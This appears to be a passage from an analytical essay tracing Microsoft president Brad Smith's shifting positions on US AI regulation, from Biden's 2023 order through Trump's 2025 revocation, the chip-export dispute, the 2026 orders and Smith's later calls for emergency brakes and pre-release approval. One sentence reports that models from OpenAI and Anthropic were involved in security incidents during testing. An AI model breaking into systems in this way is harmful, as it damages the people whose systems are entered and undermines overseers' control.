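Computerworld's *Microsoft welcomes Biden's new AI order* asked in its headline whether the welcome was good or bad. A sceptic would say Microsoft could easily praise an order that required so little of it. Microsoft had already promised to test its models and publish information about them, and it would not need permission to release one. Mehra expected companies to need specialised staff to prepare their reports, which Microsoft could afford more easily than most.

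The order could also help Microsoft sell its chatbots and coding assistants. It discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI. It also directed the General Services Administration, which helps agencies with purchasing, to give these two kinds of tools priority when approving cloud products as secure enough for federal use.

Other parts of the order were less convenient for Microsoft. Section 2(b) committed the administration to addressing the risk that "dominant firms" would use assets such as computing power and cloud storage to disadvantage competitors, and Microsoft was one of the few companies that term could describe. Section 5.3 directed agencies to act on such risks and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers, including rulemaking. The duty to report large computing clusters would also fall mainly on companies like Microsoft, since few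 others could afford to build them.

These provisions show that the order was not written simply to suit Microsoft, but they are weak evidence that the company gave anything up by welcoming it. The order did not itself restrict any company's cloud business, and the Federal Trade Commission could have investigated Microsoft without it. Smith could not have blocked the order by criticising it, and he might have lost goodwill among officials still writing the detailed rules.

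A better argument against the sceptic is that Microsoft had publicly asked for more regulation than it got, including licences that would have given a regulator power over its datacenters and the release of its most capable models. But a company risks little by supporting a law that Congress may never pass, and Microsoft could have gained from licences that smaller competitors struggled to obtain. Its comments on the cloud rule are more informative, because that rule would have imposed costs on Microsoft and the government was close enough to adopting it for lobbying to matter. In them, Microsoft asked for a lighter burden, though a company that sincerely wanted customer checks could also object to collecting data that would not help to catch anyone.

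## How Microsoft responded to the revocation, and its position since

Six months after asking the Commerce Department to lighten its cloud rule, Microsoft published a broader account of how it wanted the US to regulate AI. It appeared on November 1, 2024, four days before the presidential election. Smith and Satya Nadella wrote it with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

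Nadella, Smith and colleagues argued in *AI for startups* that governments should regulate AI only if the benefits outweigh the costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to start-ups. They wanted rules to focus on how people apply and misuse AI. They also argued that developers should be free to choose how to distribute and sell their models, and that the law should protect open-source models.

The four men did not mention licensing, safety brakes or Biden's order, and some of their requests were hard to reconcile with the blueprint. Microsoft had wanted new law for models and datacenters, whereas the joint post emphasized applications and misuse. A developer that needs a government licence is also not free to distribute its model as it likes.

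But a joint post contains only what both sides can accept, and the four men wrote that their companies "might not agree on everything". Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and that July it had published a policy agenda for what it calls "Little Tech". The post shows that Microsoft was willing to campaign without its licensing proposal, but the company may still have supported licensing.

In Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI*, published on January 3, 2025, Smith welcomed the new presidency and asked the incoming administration for investment in AI infrastructure, training for workers, and support for exports of American AI. He praised Trump's 2019 executive order on AI but did not mention Biden's order or licensing.

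He also wrote that the US "cannot afford to slow its own private sector with heavy-handed regulations", a phrase that GeekWire put in the first sentence of its report. Smith used it in a passage about exports, after arguing that China would struggle to match American private investment abroad. In the next sentence he asked for a "pragmatic export control policy". He probably meant mainly limits on selling chips and cloud services to other countries, though his words could also cover domestic rules on AI models.

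Smith did recommend keeping one thing he had praised in October 2023. He suggested that Trump build on the best results of the previous four years of AI diplomacy, including the G7's work.

### The revocation on January 20, 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the evening of his inauguration. Representatives of Microsoft and Nvidia declined to comment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch*.

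Microsoft does not seem to have commented elsewhere, though the evidence is limited. Its index of Smith's blog posts lists one about sustainability on January 16 and no others until February 17, when he wrote about investment in Poland. But the index is incomplete, since it omits the January 3 post, and Smith could have spoken about the revocation in an interview or at an event.

Microsoft had welcomed the order and asked for stricter rules, so it did not fit the picture in the Washington Examiner, which thought Silicon Valley companies were likely to be pleased by the revocation because they had opposed Biden's guidelines. But Microsoft's silence was not a protest either. The company had good reason to say nothing, whatever Smith thought of the decision. It sells to the federal government and had little to gain from criticising a new president over an order he had already revoked, and it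 would have looked odd applauding the end of something it had praised fifteen months earlier.

The revocation ended the duty to report large models, computing clusters and the results of safety tests. It also removed the order that the Commerce Department's draft rule on those reports was meant to carry out. Agencies no longer had to work towards mandatory safety guidelines for critical infrastructure.

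Much of what Microsoft had supported did not depend on Biden's order. The NIST framework predated it, and companies could still keep their voluntary commitments. Trump's January 2021 order on checking foreign cloud customers stayed in force. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department to test models, also continued, but the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

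On January 23, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, but imposed no duties on AI companies.

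Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days. David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the work with other officials, Construction Dive reported. The White House released the plan that July, listing more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

### The dispute over chip exports

Smith was far less reserved about another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had issued in its last days to limit exports of advanced AI chips. The rule sorted countries into tiers and capped GPU shipments to those in the second tier, such as Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. On February 27, five weeks after the revocation, Microsoft published a post by Smith titled *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*.

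Smith (2025) repeated his objections in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8. He accepted that the US should keep China from getting advanced chips, and he supported "qualitative standards" for datacenters abroad, which would make chips harder to divert. But he opposed the caps because customers in second-tier countries now feared losing access to American AI and might turn to Chinese suppliers.

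Smith based this on what had happened in telecommunications. American and European companies had set the early international standards, but Huawei invested in new products, the Chinese government subsidised its sales, and Huawei's equipment became the backbone of many countries' networks. He expected the country that exported AI fastest to win in the same way. He asked the Trump administration to remove the caps and keep the security standards. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole rule.

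Smith's campaign makes it less likely that Microsoft was silent in January because of a general reluctance to discuss Biden's policies. However, Microsoft had much more at stake in the chip rule. It was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on infrastructure such as datacenters, and the caps could limit its expansion in countries where it wanted to sell. The government could also still change the rule, whereas Trump had already revoked the 2023 order, which had placed little burden on Microsoft.

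### Smith's Senate testimony in 2023 and 2025

In his written testimony of May 2025, Smith left out the main proposals he had made to the Senate in September 2023 and made quite different requests on some of the same subjects.

| Theme | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Licences for the most capable models, their datacenters and high-risk applications | No AI licences; faster federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects |
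| Safety brakes | A legal requirement for AI that controls critical infrastructure | No safety brakes; investment in the electrical grid to power AI |
| A new agency | A federal agency to run the licensing system | No AI regulator; one lead agency to guide permits through the process |
| Standards | The NIST framework as a condition of some federal contracts | Security standards for datacenters that receive exported chips |

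Smith described AI as three layers in both 2023 and 2025, first to explain where he wanted new law and later to explain what the country needed to build. He also used the example of a driver's licence both times. In 2023 it was part of his argument for licensing AI, and in 2025 it was a document that AI could make easier to renew.

Security standards for datacenters come closest to carrying over from Microsoft's earlier position, since they had been part of its licensing plan. But in 2025 their aim was to stop chips from reaching China.

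On federal purchasing, he called the Office of Management and Budget's new guidance "encouraging" and liked its emphasis on removing barriers to innovation and on responsible adoption of AI. He did not repeat his request that suppliers attest to following the NIST framework.

The hearings' different purposes explain part of the change. Blumenthal had held the 2023 hearing to discuss rules for AI, while the Commerce Committee's notice in 2025 referred to an "AI race", and Smith said he would talk about how to win it. But his nine-page testimony also covered pipefitters, high school shop classes and the Future Farmers of America, so he could have mentioned licences if he had wanted senators to remember them. He did not withdraw the proposals, but he had stopped promoting them to lawmakers.

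He also put more weight on what companies would do voluntarily. He wrote that other countries would use American AI only if they trusted it, so American companies had a responsibility to develop it well. In February 2026, he told a summit in India that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety, Hersey (2026) reported for the news service MLex. Senator Hawley had pressed him on the same subject in 2023.

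### The 2026 order

In May 2026, Microsoft and Google agreed to give the US government access to their models for national security purposes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* index lists a May 5 post by Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, about evaluating AI with the renamed American center and Britain's AI Security Institute. The agreement was consistent with Microsoft's voluntary commitments of 2023.

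Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order created a voluntary partnership between the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software weaknesses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a marked change from his largely hands-off approach.

Under Trump's order, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, and Trump had put off signing it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The final order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model had to be for the order to cover it. That threshold was close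 to Microsoft's 2023 idea of using abilities instead of computing power, but the order didn't require developers above it to do anything.

Smith called Trump's order "an important step toward advancing innovation while protecting the security of the American public" and said, "We welcome this effort by the Administration" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight*). He had praised Biden's order in much the same terms, as a "critical step forward", although it required reporting and Trump's let developers choose whether to participate. Such general praise gives little indication of which approach he preferred.

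According to the 2026 order, nothing in its section on early access authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Washington Examiner overstated this when it described the order as prohibiting mandatory licensing. The clause stops officials from using the order as a basis for licences, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Smith could therefore welcome the order without contradicting what he had asked for in 2023, and he did so without calling for such a law.

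### The action against Anthropic's models

The voluntary system was only part of the government's policy. In June 2026, citing a cybersecurity risk, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide, according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* in Fortune (Nolan, 2026). Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. By July 9, Fable 5 was available again and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to the public.

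Export controls let a government restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, so several European politicians took the action as an attempt to cut them off. One French politician compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith told Nolan that they had misread the action. He said officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and, after the company refused, had used export controls in a way that led it to withdraw the model at home as well as abroad.

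Smith thought the government was right to act on an urgent security risk and that frontier models needed assessment before release, but he objected to the method. He said officials had found that export control was the only regulatory tool they could use, and that the result was "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The government had not published its criteria for choosing which models to vet or which partners to trust. Legal experts had also doubted that a law never designed for widely available online models would have survived a court challenge.

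He wanted a government that was not "heavy-handed" but had "enough of a touch" to do what was necessary. That could have meant a licensing system or something much weaker. He also openly gave a commercial reason for wanting clear rules. Microsoft wanted to sell its services around the world, and customers would buy them only if they were confident that the supply would continue.

### A return to mandatory rules

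Smith was more specific on September 23, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He told Bloomberg that he supported independent safety evaluations of AI and wanted to make sure that AI systems stayed under human control, according to IT之家's *微软总裁布拉德·史密斯支持独立评估AI安全，还要确保系统处于人类控制之下* (2026).

Six days later, Trump met the leaders of the big AI companies and published a voluntary accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, listed the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and form board committees to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text left open the possibility of turning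 these steps into law later.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The missing signature doesn't prove that Microsoft objected to the accord. But in a BBC podcast released on October 11, Smith said that voluntary pledges of this kind were a good step and no longer enough. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, described three measures that he discussed:

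- **An emergency brake** for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. The companies running the models would have one, and so would the cloud infrastructure underneath.
- **Incident reports**, required by law, so that victims would learn when an AI agent had broken into their systems.
- **Approval before release**, with government evaluators signing off frontier models.

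The first measure was Microsoft's old safety brake, with the same backup in the datacenter but a wider scope. Leong (2026) reported in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* that Nadella also called for an emergency brake. The incident reports were a newer idea and addressed a problem that had become real, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing.

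Smith called the third measure, government approval before release, the biggest and most important. He had described it to Senator Ossoff in 2023 as a licence to deploy, and he again compared it to aircraft certification. This time he was more tentative. In Constantin's account, he treated it as a question of whether evaluators should sign off models, and said people should "think about how to apply" the experience of other industries to AI. He supported mandatory testing in principle, but not yet a particular bill.

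On October 13, Microsoft President Brad Smith told reporters in Dublin, on the eve of an international AI summit, that industry and governments must "act with urgency" on "real and effective safety standards", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Smith changed his position most on who should lead in setting the rules. In 2023 he had wanted a new American agency, but he now told the BBC that Britain was best placed to lead because its AI Security Institute was better at testing models than any other body in the world. He also thought that the American government viewed Britain more favourably than it viewed the EU. However, British approval would not bind a company releasing a model in the US unless the American government agreed to require or recognise it.
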